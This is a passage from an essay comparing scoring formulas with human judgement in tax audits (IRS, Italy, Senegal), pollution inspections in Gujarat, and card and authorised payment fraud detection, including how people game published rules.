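TIGTA's test was demanding because the top band had to beat all 19 others, and in the smallest class each band contained only about six returns. In the largest class, the average extra tax rose from $3,921 in the lowest band to $11,151 in the highest, so the score was still informative. In another class, the average was $3,610 in the lowest band and $2,933 in the highest, so the score seems to have been of little use there for choosing among returns that already had high scores. Classifiers had also removed some returns before the audits, which may have made the remaining scores look more or less informative than they were.

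TIGTA did not measure gaming, and poor results at the top of the list are not good evidence of it, because Hoffman and colleagues found a similar weakness in returns filed in 1970, before the IRS had fully introduced DIF. Among the returns with scores high enough for an audit, the rank correlation between the score and the change in tax ranged from 0.13 to 0.43 across classes. DIF still did far better than chance. For people with medium incomes and no business, auditing the highest scores would have changed the tax by an average of $802 per return, compared with $93 for random selection and $1,800 for perfect selection.

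### Italy's published revenue figures

The Italian system, called *studi di settore* (sector studies), covered self-employed people and businesses with annual revenue of up to about 5.2 million euros. For each type of business, the tax agency used past declarations to estimate how revenue depended on things like costs, staff, equipment and the size and location of the premises. Each year a business entered its details into a program called Gerico, which calculated its predicted revenue. If the business declared at least that much, the agency could not audit it on the basis of the sector study but could still audit it for other reasons.

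The agency released Gerico several months after the tax year ended but before businesses had to file. A café owner could therefore see the predicted figure before deciding how much revenue to declare.

Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori (2024), in *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance*, analysed more than 26 million of these files from 2007 to 2016. Declared revenue bunched heavily at the predicted figure or just above it. In the files from 2007 to 2010, bunching added 9.6 times as many files within one percentage point above the figure as would otherwise have been there.

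The owners had almost certainly adjusted their declarations rather than their sales, because the year was over by the time they learned the figure. Bunching was more common in provinces where other measures suggested more tax evasion. It was also more common among self-employed people than among companies, and in trades that sell directly to consumers, who rarely report what they paid.

Unlike the bunching in Colombia, this bunching may have helped the government, because some businesses reached the predicted figure by declaring more than they otherwise would have. A simplified version of the model used by Di Gregorio and colleagues shows how. Suppose each business would hide 30,000 euros if all faced the same audit risk. The agency then publishes a figure of 100,000 euros and audits fewer of the businesses that declare at least that much, so any business safely above the figure would hide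 40,000 euros.

| True revenue | Declared with equal audit risk | Declared with the published figure |
|---|---|---|
| €110,000 | €80,000 | €80,000 |
| €120,000 | €90,000 | €100,000 |
| €200,000 | €170,000 | €160,000 |

The first business could avoid the higher audit risk by declaring 100,000 euros, but it could then hide only 10,000, so it prefers to take the risk. The second declares 10,000 euros more to reach the safe figure. It still cheats but pays more tax than before, so its response is partly gaming and partly improvement. The third hides more because its audit risk is lower. Publishing the figure raises more tax only if enough businesses behave like the second to make up for those that behave like the third.

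Santoro (2017), in *Do Small Businesses Respond to a Change in Tax Audit Rules*, found evidence of the third kind of response in a separate Italian scheme. Until 2005, small businesses that used stricter accounting standards had a particularly low audit risk. After the government ended this arrangement in 2006, reported profits and turnover rose among the businesses most likely to think their risk had increased. His data covered 71,000 businesses from 2005 to 2008.

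### Whether publication raised more tax

Di Gregorio and colleagues used a reform that began in 2011 to estimate the overall effect of a larger reward. Businesses that declared the predicted revenue and passed certain accounting checks gained protection from more types of audit, and the agency had one year less to audit them. The government also encouraged closer scrutiny of other businesses. It introduced the new rules in different sectors at different times, so the researchers could compare sectors that already had the rules with sectors that did not yet have them.

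Some businesses that had declared less than the predicted figure raised their declarations towards it, and some that had declared more lowered theirs. On average, reported revenue rose by about 12 percent and gross profit by 16.2 percent over six years. Reported costs rose too, which offset part of the extra revenue, and the data do not show how many of these costs were real. The businesses in this comparison had filed every year from 2007 to 2016, and they tended to be larger and more compliant than average.

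Di Gregorio and colleagues conclude that even before the reform, the published figure worked better than a secret rule would have. This conclusion depends on their model, because Italy did not try a secret rule on similar businesses. They argue that if a larger reward for reaching the figure raised more tax, a smaller reward must have been better than none. That follows only under certain conditions, including that the agency audits few of these businesses.

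Their secret rule also gives every business in a group the same chance of an audit, while DIF, which is also secret, gives some returns a much higher chance than others. Taxpayers who suspect that large deductions attract attention may claim less even if they don't know the formula. The Italian result therefore does not show that the IRS would raise more tax by publishing DIF.

### Misreported inputs, and the system that followed

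A business could also lower its target. If a restaurant did not report a waiter and some of its tables, Gerico would predict less revenue. Ferrara, Campagna and Atella warn in *Disentangling Tax Evasion from Inefficiency in Firms Tax Declaration* that firms could evade tax by adjusting both their revenue and their costs towards a threshold they knew in advance.

Bunching cannot show how often businesses lowered their predicted revenue instead of declaring more. A restaurant that raises its declared revenue from 90,000 to 100,000 euros looks the same in the data as one that cuts its predicted revenue from 110,000 to 100,000, but only the first pays more tax as a result. Di Gregorio and colleagues' main model takes predicted revenue as given, so it does not capture businesses manipulating that figure.

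Santoro and Fiorio (2011), in *Taxpayer Behavior When Audit Rules Are Known*, studied 23,000 manufacturing firms in the 2005 tax year. They found that larger firms tended to declare more, as their model predicted. They also note that the agency revealed only part of the information behind its audit rule. A firm that understated its inputs could see how this changed its predicted revenue, but could not be sure the agency would believe the figures. An agency can therefore publish a target without publishing every check it makes on what firms report.

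From the 2018 tax year, Italy replaced the sector studies with reliability scores called ISA. Each business receives a score from 1 to 10, and a high score brings benefits such as less auditing. Businesses can still calculate their scores before filing and declare more income to improve them. Some benefits start at particular scores, so businesses still have cut-offs to aim for. The data used by Di Gregorio and colleagues end in 2016, so they cannot show whether the change reduced gaming.

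### Whether secrecy or the screener protects the score

The IRS uses DIF to find people who owe more tax, and it could lose that ability if they learned to avoid high scores. The Italian agency published its figures so that businesses would respond to them. A café owner could not have declared another 10,000 euros to meet a target she didn't know. Publishing a formula therefore makes more sense when the response it encourages is useful in itself.

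Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to hold an agency to account. TIGTA could test DIF because it had access to the scores, but it identified the taxpayer classes only by letter. The public therefore cannot tell which class's formula worked badly or judge whether the IRS was right to reject the recommendation. Italy's agency published technical reports on its formulas every year and let economists study the individual files.

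In the US, classifiers probably do more to protect honest taxpayers with unusual returns than to protect DIF from gaming. If someone published the formula tomorrow, most of the people who used it to lower their scores would no longer appear on the classifiers' lists. Random audits could still find some of them and provide the data to repair the formula. The repair would take years, which is also a reason to keep DIF secret.

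These are inferences from how the system works, because none of the studies isolates the effect of secrecy or of human screening. Nobody has compared similar American taxpayers with and without access to DIF, as Björkegren and colleagues did with their formula in Kenya. The value of the classifiers would be easier to measure. The IRS could have them mark a random sample of returns and then audit the whole sample, as it said it was doing in 1979. It could publish how often they were right without revealing the formula.

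## Inspectors compared with rules in Senegal and Gujarat

From 2018, Senegal's tax administration tested more directly how much human selectors add once a risk score exists, which the American evidence on tax audits does not show. Inspectors chose about half of the planned audits, and the administration used a risk score to select most of the rest. A second Senegalese experiment compared officials with algorithms at valuing property. Two experiments in the Indian state of Gujarat studied pollution control, one involving government inspectors and the other private auditors whose customers were the plants they checked.

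### How Senegal divided its audits

Before 2018, Senegalese inspectors chose all the firms they audited. In a desk audit, a single inspector checks a firm's tax returns from the office, often without the firm knowing. In a full audit, a team visits the firm and can request information for up to a year. A committee in the director-general's office reviewed the choices for full audits, but for desk audits each inspector proposed a list to the head of the unit. Bachas (2018) wrote in *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity* that discretion lets inspectors use soft information but risks misjudgement, bias and corruption.

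*Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr, 2018) describes the plan for the experiment. Inspectors first chose firms to audit, without seeing the algorithm's selections. The researchers then ranked the firms in each tax office by risk score and took about the same number from the top. The first year's 317 full audits were split almost evenly between the two lists, with 16 firms on both. Of the 798 desk audits, 278 came only from the inspectors' list, 285 only from the risk-score list, 33 from both, and 202 from a random draw by the researchers.

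To build the score, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?*, combined each firm's tax declarations with customs records, government payments to suppliers and, in later years, reports from trading partners. From these they calculated two kinds of indicator, discrepancies and anomalies. A discrepancy is a conflict between a firm's declaration and someone else's record, as when a firm declares sales of 200 million CFA francs but customs and government records show 300 million. An anomaly is a large difference from similar firms, such as an unusually low profit margin.

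The last version of the score used four discrepancies and six anomalies. In simplified form,

score for one year = sum of (weight × severity) over all the indicators

risk score = weighted sum of the scores for the past four years

Severity ran from 1 to 10, and recent years counted slightly more. Discrepancies had larger weights than anomalies, because an anomaly such as a low profit margin can result from bad luck or bad management.

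The researchers set the weights by judgement because, unlike the IRS, they had no large set of random audits from which to estimate them, and few past audit results existed in digital form. They also tried a random forest, a machine learning method that combines many decision trees. It predicted past evasion about as well as the simple indicators, but they preferred the indicators because inspectors could understand them.

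### How much evasion each method found

The reported results have changed considerably since the first drafts.

| Version | Audits carried out, score compared with inspectors | Evasion found, score compared with inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 draft | 4 percentage points less likely to start | No significant difference in the main estimates |
| 2024 abstract | Less likely | Similar amount |
| 2025 paper, earlier abstract | 18 points less likely | 89% less |
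| 2025 paper, later abstract | 17 points less likely | 47% less |

The 47 percent figure appears to be the current one. It is in the World Bank's later abstract of Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025), *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, and in Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026), *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*, which contains the code behind the results. The 89 percent figure comes from an earlier abstract of the same paper and remains in the listing for the version from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of economists. None of the abstracts explains the change.

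In January 2026, two World Bank reviewers reran the code on the original data and reproduced every table and figure in the main part of the paper (Reyes Retana and Smith 2026, *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*). Their check makes a calculation error less likely, but it could not show whether the tax administration's records were complete.

The difference from the early drafts is easier to understand, because in 2022 the researchers had only partial data on audit results. They called their findings preliminary and planned to replace the data with records digitised by hand. The 2022 draft was also partly inconsistent, since its abstract credited inspectors with larger total fines but the estimates in the text showed no significant difference in the amounts.

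*How to Target Enforcement at Scale?* (Brockmeyer, 2024) reported that audits selected by the score were faster. But the 2025 paper found them less cost-effective, so the time saved did not make up for the evasion they missed.

### Where the inspectors' advantage came from

Part of the advantage probably came from the size of the firms. In the 2022 draft, the firms the tax administration chose had declared 53 percent more in sales, on average, than those the score chose. If both groups hid the same share of their sales, the average audit from the score's list would find about 35 percent less. The score even treated low declared sales as a warning sign, which is reasonable for finding dishonest firms but not for finding the most money. A revised formula could easily give more weight to size, but the 2025 paper estimates that even a machine learning algorithm would have raised detected evasion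 only moderately, so a better formula might not have closed the gap.

Inspectors also did better where records were scarce. Records from third parties existed for only about 28 percent of taxpayers. Bachas and colleagues found in 2022 that the score's audits were more likely than the inspectors' to uncover evasion among firms with such records, but less likely among firms without them. This fits the idea that inspectors have soft information, which should matter most when there is little hard information for a formula to use. But these results are also preliminary, and the researchers did not record what the inspectors knew about each firm.

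The lower yield of the score's audits may reflect less effort by inspectors as well as worse selection. The same inspectors audited both their own cases and the score's, and their spreadsheets marked the cases they had not chosen as "New methods", so they could start their own cases first and examine them more carefully. The researchers put the desk audits in random order but could not make inspectors follow it. For the desk audits, inspectors could not tell the score's cases from the random ones, so comparing those two groups would avoid this problem. However, it would show only whether the score did better than chance, not whether it did better than an inspector.

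Giving inspectors the information behind the score did not help much either. For some randomly chosen desk audits, inspectors received the main warning signs or a spreadsheet with the firm's data. This made them more likely to start the audit, but in the 2022 draft it did not significantly increase what they found.

### Whether gaming or bribery can explain the result

Gaming cannot explain the score's poor results in the first year. The first score used data for 2012 to 2016, before the tax administration had selected any firm this way, so firms had no score to respond to when they earned or declared that income. Later scores used newer declarations, and by then inspectors had received a note listing the indicators. An inspector could have shared the list with firms, but there is no evidence that firms learned the criteria. Bachas and colleagues treated firms' behaviour as fixed and did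 not set out to measure gaming.

The inspectors' advantage therefore supports the narrower claim that experienced people can know things a formula omits. It doesn't directly support the argument that a score needs human oversight because people will game it. If firms did learn the criteria, the discrepancies would be harder to fake than the anomalies, because someone else supplies half of each comparison. Firms could still find ways around them, though. Bachas and colleagues cite research in which taxpayers facing new third-party records moved their evasion to items that were harder to verify. A Senegalese firm might declare all the sales that customs could see and then invent some expenses.

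The algorithm did not reduce corruption. The researchers surveyed about 750 firms in the Dakar region in 2020 and 2021, and had planned to ask about bribes, gifts and attempts at collusion. One likely reason is that the score changed only which firms were chosen. An inspector who wanted a bribe could still ask for one during the audit, regardless of who had chosen the firm. The result does not mean that inspectors were honest when they chose firms themselves.

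### Algorithms that valued property better than officials

In the property tax experiment, the algorithms did much better than people. For *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) worked with the same tax administration on a digital property census in Dakar between 2021 and 2023. Owners in Senegal pay tax on the annual rent their property earns or could earn, but most rental agreements are informal and the state has no reliable list of prices. Officials had therefore visited each property and used their judgement.

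The researchers randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods, with more than 41,600 properties, into two equal groups. In one group, officials set the property values themselves. In the other, they recorded each property's features on a tablet, and an algorithm combined these with satellite data to predict the value. The researchers also calculated values for the second group with a simpler algorithm, which used only location and built area and needed nothing from the officials.

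To judge the results, the researchers asked certified property assessors to value 2,289 of the properties. The first algorithm's average error was 45 percent smaller than the officials', and the simpler algorithm's was 56 percent smaller. The simpler algorithm had fitted the assessors' values less well when the researchers built it, but the first one became less accurate in use because the officials had entered some features wrongly.

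The officials' errors favoured the rich. For the most expensive fifth of properties, their valuations led to an average tax of 1.7 percent of the true rental value, while the law implied 8.6 percent. The two algorithms raised this to 5.2 and 6.6 percent. For the cheapest fifth, the officials' valuations led to a tax of 3.8 percent, close to the 4.4 percent required. Differences between officials accounted for 34 percent of the variation in the errors.

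Knebelmann and colleagues argue that officials undervalued expensive houses because they did not know what such houses were worth, rather than because they took bribes. When the researchers showed officials photographs of properties and asked for estimates, the officials again undervalued the expensive ones, although they had nothing to gain. In the census itself, the pattern of undervaluation was similar whether or not the official had met the owner, and bribery is difficult without a meeting. This is fairly strong evidence against bribery as the main cause, but it does not rule out bribes in individual cases. Officials also showed a bias in the photograph test, valuing the same property 31 percent lower when the researchers described its owner as retired.

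The comparison gives the algorithms an advantage, since the researchers used assessors' values both to build and to judge them. To deal with this, the researchers tested the algorithms on properties they had not used to build them. They also built versions from values that residents gave in surveys. These versions were less accurate but still did better than the officials.

Officials were less likely than the algorithm to overvalue the cheapest properties. They also did relatively better when they met the owner or when someone was renting the property, probably because they could learn the actual rent. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest that a government worried about overtaxing poor owners could let officials value the cheapest fifth of properties and use the simpler algorithm for the rest. The government would first need a way to identify the cheapest fifth without relying on the officials.

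The experiment did not test whether owners would game the simpler algorithm. The researchers think the risk is small because this algorithm uses only location and built area, which owners can't easily disguise from a satellite. Officials can't change these inputs either, so the algorithm also protects against gaming by insiders. The algorithm that used officials' descriptions lacks this protection, as did Colombia's poverty score.

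### Why the two Senegalese studies disagree

Both studies involved Sarr and the same administration, so the difference probably lies in the tasks and the people who did them. Knebelmann and colleagues point out that the audit inspectors were highly skilled. The property officials had less training and lower pay than the assessors whose work they were trying to match.

The property researchers could also train their algorithms on correct answers, using 4,916 valuations by assessors. The audit researchers had no comparable record of how much tax firms had evaded, so they had to guess which warning signs mattered most. A satellite can record a house's size and location, which largely determine its value, whereas firms try to hide tax evasion, often in transactions that leave no record outside their own books.

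The researchers also judged success differently. They checked property values against independent assessors' valuations, but measured evasion only by what the inspectors found, including in cases the inspectors had not wanted.

An experiment in Peru suggests that discretion also helps when managers know their own staff. Cermeno Leon and Ferreira (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, compared managers with an algorithm at assigning enforcement cases to analysts. Under the algorithm, the share of cases finished on time fell by about 5 percentage points, from 40 percent. The managers, unlike the algorithm, had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts. The algorithm did not affect fines or appeals, so the managers' knowledge made the work faster without changing its results.

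### Pollution inspections in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) compared inspectors' judgement in Gujarat with random selection rather than a risk score. The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator and a sample of 960 industrial plants, and roughly doubled the number of inspections at a randomly chosen group of them. The regulator normally decided which plants to inspect, but it had to assign the extra inspections at random.

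Plants that received the extra inspections complied with the pollution limits only slightly more often than other plants, and their average emissions did not fall significantly. Inspectors found more violations, but few of the additional ones were extreme. The regulator imposed its main penalties, such as ordering a plant to close, mostly on extreme polluters, so a plant slightly over the limit had little reason to fear another visit.

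The experiment alone could not separate the effect of more inspections from the effect of choosing them at random. Duflo and colleagues therefore built a model in which the regulator has an imperfect idea of how much each plant pollutes and sends inspectors where it expects them to reduce pollution most. They estimated that the regulator's own inspections reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. With the regulator choosing, half the plants could expect less than one inspection a year, while the plants it thought dirtiest might receive ten.

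The officials did not need to know much to have this advantage. Suppose 50 of 1,000 plants are extreme polluters. Inspectors who visit 100 plants at random will find about 5 of them. If officials choose the 100 and find 15, they have done three times as well, but they have still made 85 visits to other plants and missed 35 extreme polluters. Duflo and colleagues concluded that the regulator's information was poor and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

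The estimate of three times is evidence that discretion works better than random choice, but a good score would be much harder to beat. A formula based on the regulator's readings from earlier inspections might have matched or improved on its choices, but nobody tested this. The experiment also did not measure gaming, so it cannot show whether plants had learned to avoid suspicion.

This comparison leaves out a benefit of random inspections. Like the IRS's random audits, they can reveal problems where nobody expected any, including at plants that an official has a private reason to trust.

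### Auditors paid by the plants they checked

An earlier experiment in Gujarat shows that human checks can work badly when the party being checked pays for them. The state required many polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied this system at 473 plants over two years. Under the usual arrangement, the auditors' readings bunched just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common form of air pollution, while independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. As in Colombia, the people who recorded the facts falsified them to get favoured cases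 past a cut-off. But in Gujarat the plants had hired those people, so both benefited from the gaming.

For about half the plants, the researchers changed the arrangement in several ways:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so that a plant could not choose a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements, and the auditors did not know in advance which ones.
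- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeated measurements.

Auditors under the researchers' new arrangement were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the limit. Auditors who worked under both arrangements in the same period reported more truthfully under the new one. Their honesty therefore depended on who hired them and who might check their work, not just on character or skill.

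The plants also reduced their actual emissions, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the heaviest polluters made the largest reductions. As long as a plant could buy a reading just below the limit, it had little reason to spend money on cleaner equipment.

The researchers introduced random assignment, central pay and repeated measurements together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The three may depend on one another. A plant could still bribe a centrally paid auditor, though repeated measurements might expose this. An auditor who could lose customers by telling the truth might lie despite the risk of an occasional check.

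### Keeping discretion from being bought

The Senegalese inspectors and the Gujarat regulator used their discretion to choose which firms to inspect. Their choices appear to have found more evasion and prevented more pollution than the alternatives did, so bribery had not made those choices worthless. But the results do not rule out bribery, because both are averages, and an average can be good even if some officials regularly spare the firms that pay them.

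Private auditors were supposed to report what they found, but under the usual arrangement a plant could buy the report it wanted. The remedy took away the plant's power to choose and pay its auditor and let someone else detect false readings. It did not require replacing auditors with a formula.

The same remedy is harder to apply to the choice of whom to examine. An engineer can check a false reading, but audit results would not show that an inspector had taken money to leave a firm off his list. A tax office could look for such favours by auditing a random sample of the firms each inspector passed over and comparing the evasion found across inspectors. Senegal's experiment included 202 random desk audits in its first year. For such audits to detect favours, someone other than the inspector who left the firm out would have to do them, ideally without knowing who that inspector was.

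## Payment fraud and opponents who keep adapting

A bank that issues payment cards has to judge each payment as it arrives, while a tax office can spend months choosing and examining a firm. Fraudsters can also try again within minutes. Banks use both scores and human investigators to catch fraud, so card fraud is a good test of the idea that people adapt to new tricks while formulas do not.

### How a bank looks for card fraud

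Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2018), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system modelled on one that their industrial partner used routinely. It has five layers:

1. The payment terminal checks things like the PIN, the card's status and the available balance.
2. Blocking rules refuse payments that are almost certainly fraudulent.
3. Scoring rules give each remaining payment a fraud score. A rule might give a score of 0.95 to a payment made less than an hour after another one on a different continent.
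4. A statistical model, trained on past payments, compares the payment with the cardholder's usual spending and estimates the probability of fraud.
5. Investigators look at the payments that seem riskiest and call the cardholders to find out whether they made them.

The investigators also write the rules in the second and third layers. They cannot edit the statistical model, but it learns from their verdicts. When they confirm a fraud, they block the card and check its other recent payments.

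Only about 0.2 percent of the payments in the study's data were fraudulent, so even a good model raises many false alarms. Suppose a bank handles 200,000 payments a day, of which 400 are fraudulent. A model that catches 90 percent of the frauds and wrongly flags 1 percent of the genuine payments would produce about 2,360 alerts a day, about 85 percent of them false. A team that can check 100 alerts a day would need more than three weeks to check one day's alerts.

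The system therefore ranks payments by risk and sends investigators only the top few. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues judge it by its precision, the share of checked cards that have fraud on them. In their example, investigators check 100 cards and find fraud on 40, a precision of 40 percent. If only 50 cards had fraud on them that day, the highest possible precision was 50 percent, and the system achieved four fifths of that.

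Investigators' verdicts arrive quickly, but they cover only a tiny share of payments. For the rest, the bank waits for cardholders to complain. If nobody disputes a payment within a set time, such as a month, the system records it as genuine. Online shops face a similar delay. According to *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018), a shop's own reviewers usually decide within minutes or hours, but chargebacks, which take disputed payments back from the shop, often arrive late. Some shops have no reviewers.

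*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) points out that blocking a suspicious payment hides the outcome that would have shown whether it was fraudulent. The system can therefore keep wrongly blocking the same kinds of legitimate payment unless a customer complains or someone investigates.

### Opponents who can try again

Most borrowers apply for a few loans in their own names, and the results stay on their credit records. A card fraudster can try many payments with different stolen cards, see which succeed and tell accomplices. The Kenyan swindler with 30 SIM cards was more like a card fraudster than an ordinary borrower.

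*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) notes that fraudsters have a limited number of cards and often learn the result of an attempt late, partly because a person investigates before the bank blocks the card. Human review can therefore slow the fraudsters' learning as well as the bank's.

A fraudster also has no honest way to get a better score. The Italian café owner could reach the published figure by declaring more of her revenue, but a thief cannot become the rightful cardholder. If banks disclosed the formula, thieves could game it and no honest improvement would offset the harm, so banks have a better case for secrecy here than lenders do.

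*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) formalized this kind of contest seven years before Brückner and Scheffer did. Its main example was email spam. Simple filters worked well until spammers learned to disguise their messages. When the filters' owners adapted, the spammers found new disguises.

As in Hardt and colleagues' later model, the spammer disguises a message only if he gains more by getting it through than he loses by disguising it. This limits how heavily he can disguise it, because a message that no longer sells anything is not worth sending. The designer works out how the spammer would change his messages to beat an ordinary filter, then builds a new filter for the changed messages.

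This filter did much better than an ordinary one in their spam experiments. But the model assumes that each side knows the other's costs, that the spammer does not expect the filter to allow for his disguises, and that he knows exactly how the filter works. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped that last assumption and showed that an attacker could still learn enough about some simple filters to get past them. Secrecy therefore gives less protection against someone who can keep testing the system.

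### A score that changes every day

In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues wrote that the only remedy in use was for people to keep rebuilding the filter by hand. At the time, it was fair to describe the algorithm as fixed and the people as adaptive. That description does not fit the system in Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' study, which usually retrained its model at the end of each day. Investigators also added rules against new kinds of fraud and removed rules that raised too many false alarms.

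The two kinds of adaptation depend on each other. The model largely decides which payments the investigators see, and the investigators supply its most recent training data. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues worried that the much larger number of older payments would drown out these verdicts. They therefore trained one model on the verdicts and another on the older payments, and gave them equal weight:

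fraud score = ½ × estimate from recent verdicts + ½ × estimate from older payments

They report that this worked well in tests on more than 75 million payments. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) uses the same kind of combination and calls investigators' feedback very important for keeping up with changes in the data.

However, averaging can delay the response to a new trick. Suppose the first model has learned to recognise the trick and gives a payment that uses it a score of 0.95, but the second has not and gives it 0.15. The average is 0.55. There are so many payments each day that investigators see only those with scores close to 1, so they probably would not see this one. The bank accepts this delay in exchange for fewer false alarms.

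A model retrained every night still learns from frauds that criminals have already committed, so frequent retraining is also not a way of anticipating new ones. Dalvi and colleagues point out that methods for tracking changing data treat the changes as independent of the filter, whereas spammers change their messages because of it. Zrnic and colleagues' model suggests that whether learning from past frauds is good enough depends partly on which side revises faster.

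Investigators are still faster in one respect, because they can write a rule after seeing a few similar cases, while the model needs many labelled examples. But their rules catch only the kinds of fraud they have already discovered, and different investigators write different rules.

### What investigators add, and what nobody has measured

Investigators provide information the model cannot get elsewhere, because a phone call to the cardholder can settle within hours whether a payment was fraudulent, which might otherwise take a month. When they check the other recent payments on a stolen card, they may also find frauds that the model missed because it gave them low scores.

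It is much harder to say how accurate the investigators are. The precision figure measures how well the system ranks payments, not how well investigators judge them. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues treat the investigators' verdicts as correct. This is reasonable when a cardholder says she did not make a payment, but it means their results cannot show how often investigators are wrong. Their experiments compared ways of training the model, not a bank with investigators and one without, so they cannot show how many new kinds of fraud people discovered first.

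Card fraud investigators, like the IRS's classifiers, mostly see cases that already have high scores. The IRS deals with this by auditing some returns at random, but random checks would find very little card fraud. A team that spent 5 of its 100 daily checks on randomly chosen payments would expect to find one fraud every 100 days. Random tax audits find something to correct far more often. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues say investigators would ignore requests to check payments that were probably genuine.

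Banks can manage without random checks more easily than tax offices because card fraud has a victim who usually notices. If a new trick gets low risk scores, cardholders' complaints will eventually reveal it, so investigators help mainly by finding it sooner.

That contribution shrinks when there are too many alerts. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues warn that investigators may start to ignore alerts after many false alarms, and *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* also mentions alarm fatigue. Fraud teams therefore have a practical reason to automate some of the work. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) proposes a framework for deciding when to do so, based on fresh audit evidence and the reviewers' workload. A bank could measure errors by people and by the model in the same way if it regularly had a second team repeat a random sample of decisions without knowing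 the first verdict.

### Scams in which the victim makes the payment

The banking trade association UK Finance divides payment fraud into two kinds. In unauthorised fraud, someone other than the account holder makes the payment, for example with stolen card details. In authorised fraud, a criminal tricks the account holder into sending the money, so the account holder is the human judge the criminal has to convince.

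UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes two types of authorised fraud. In the first, the victim means to pay someone genuine, such as her solicitor, but the criminal redirects the money to himself. In the second, she pays the person she intended to pay, but the investment, purchase or romance is fake. Losses from the first type fell to about £139 million in 2025, less than a quarter of the total, compared with more than half in 2020. Losses from the second type rose 35 percent that year to £437 million.

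Automated checks may explain part of this difference. A bank can warn a customer that the name she typed does not match the account, which helps when a criminal has redirected a payment but not when she knows the name and trusts the person. UK Finance says that such customers are likely to go ahead regardless of the warning.

These scams also corrupt the training data. A cardholder may spot a stranger's purchase on her next statement, but the victim of a fake investment can believe in it for years. If a bank labeled undisputed transfers as genuine after a month, as the card system did, it would train its model to classify these payments as safe.

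Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of authorised fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. According to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), victims got back 88 percent of the money the rules covered in the first 18 months, and banks rejected only 3 percent of claims on the grounds that the customer had been too careless. Banks now bear much of the loss from these scams, so they have a stronger reason to stop doubtful payments. The European loan officers lacked a similar incentive because their pay did not depend on defaults.

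### Bank staff as targets and as safeguards

Criminals can also deceive a bank's staff by pretending to be a customer. UK Finance does not count this separately. The closest figure is for telephone banking fraud, in which a criminal uses stolen details to access someone's account by phone and move money out. These losses fell from £29.6 million in 2016 to £7.9 million in 2025, the lowest figure UK Finance has reported. The organisation attributes part of the fall to voice recognition software, but people also use telephone banking less than they did.

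This is only a rough guide, because it does not show how many of the criminals spoke to an employee, and staff in branches and card call centres can be deceived too. By contrast, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026) reports that identity fraud cases in a national database rose by 9 percent in the first half of 2026, to nearly 130,000. But that figure does not show whether the impostors fooled people or automated checks. The British data therefore provide no good evidence that criminals are deceiving bank staff more often.

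Staff can also stop scams that software would miss. Under a British scheme called the Banking Protocol, branch employees learn to recognise possible victims and call the police. In April 2025, one employee became suspicious of two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 and wanted another £15,000. Police arrested the roofers, who were waiting outside in their van. The bank's payment records would have shown the two amounts but not that the roofers were waiting outside.

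In 2025 the scheme led to 12,034 emergency calls and, by UK Finance's estimate, prevented losses of £58.8 million, or about £4,900 per call. This is some of the best evidence that human judgement helps prevent payment fraud. However, UK Finance does not report how many calls were false alarms or how many victims the staff failed to spot, and the scheme protects only people who go to a branch or post office.

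### Whether fraud has moved from machines to people

UK Finance's figures show both kinds of fraud since 2020. They include money that victims later got back. UK Finance counts each defrauded card or account as a separate case, so one victim can be counted several times.

| Year | Unauthorised losses | Authorised losses | Authorised share of losses | Unauthorised cases | Authorised cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
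| 2020 | £783.8m | £420.7m | 35% | 2.91m | 155,000 |
| 2021 | £730.4m | £583.2m | 44% | 2.91m | 196,000 |
| 2022 | £726.9m | £485.2m | 40% | 2.78m | 207,000 |
| 2023 | £708.7m | £459.7m | 39% | 2.73m | 232,000 |
| 2024 | £744.2m | £484.0m | 39% | 3.44m | 231,000 |
| 2025 | £703.4m | £576.4m | 45% | 3.81m | 248,000 |

Authorised fraud made up a larger share of losses in 2025, but both authorised and unauthorised cases became more common, and unauthorised cases grew faster. Criminals kept trying to get past banks' automated defences. Attempted unauthorised fraud, including what banks blocked, rose from £2.25 billion in 2024 to about £2.38 billion in 2025. Unauthorised losses fell because banks blocked a larger share of these attempts. The authorised share of losses was only slightly higher than in 2021, so the table does not show a steady trend.

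The first half of 2026 looks more like a real shift. According to LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026), authorised losses rose by 22 percent from a year earlier, to £316 million, and cases rose by 25 percent. Unauthorised losses fell by 2 percent, to £343.5 million, and cases fell by 17 percent. But The Paypers' *UK Finance* (2026), another news report on the same figures, adds that losses from unauthorised access to online, phone and mobile banking rose by 15 percent.

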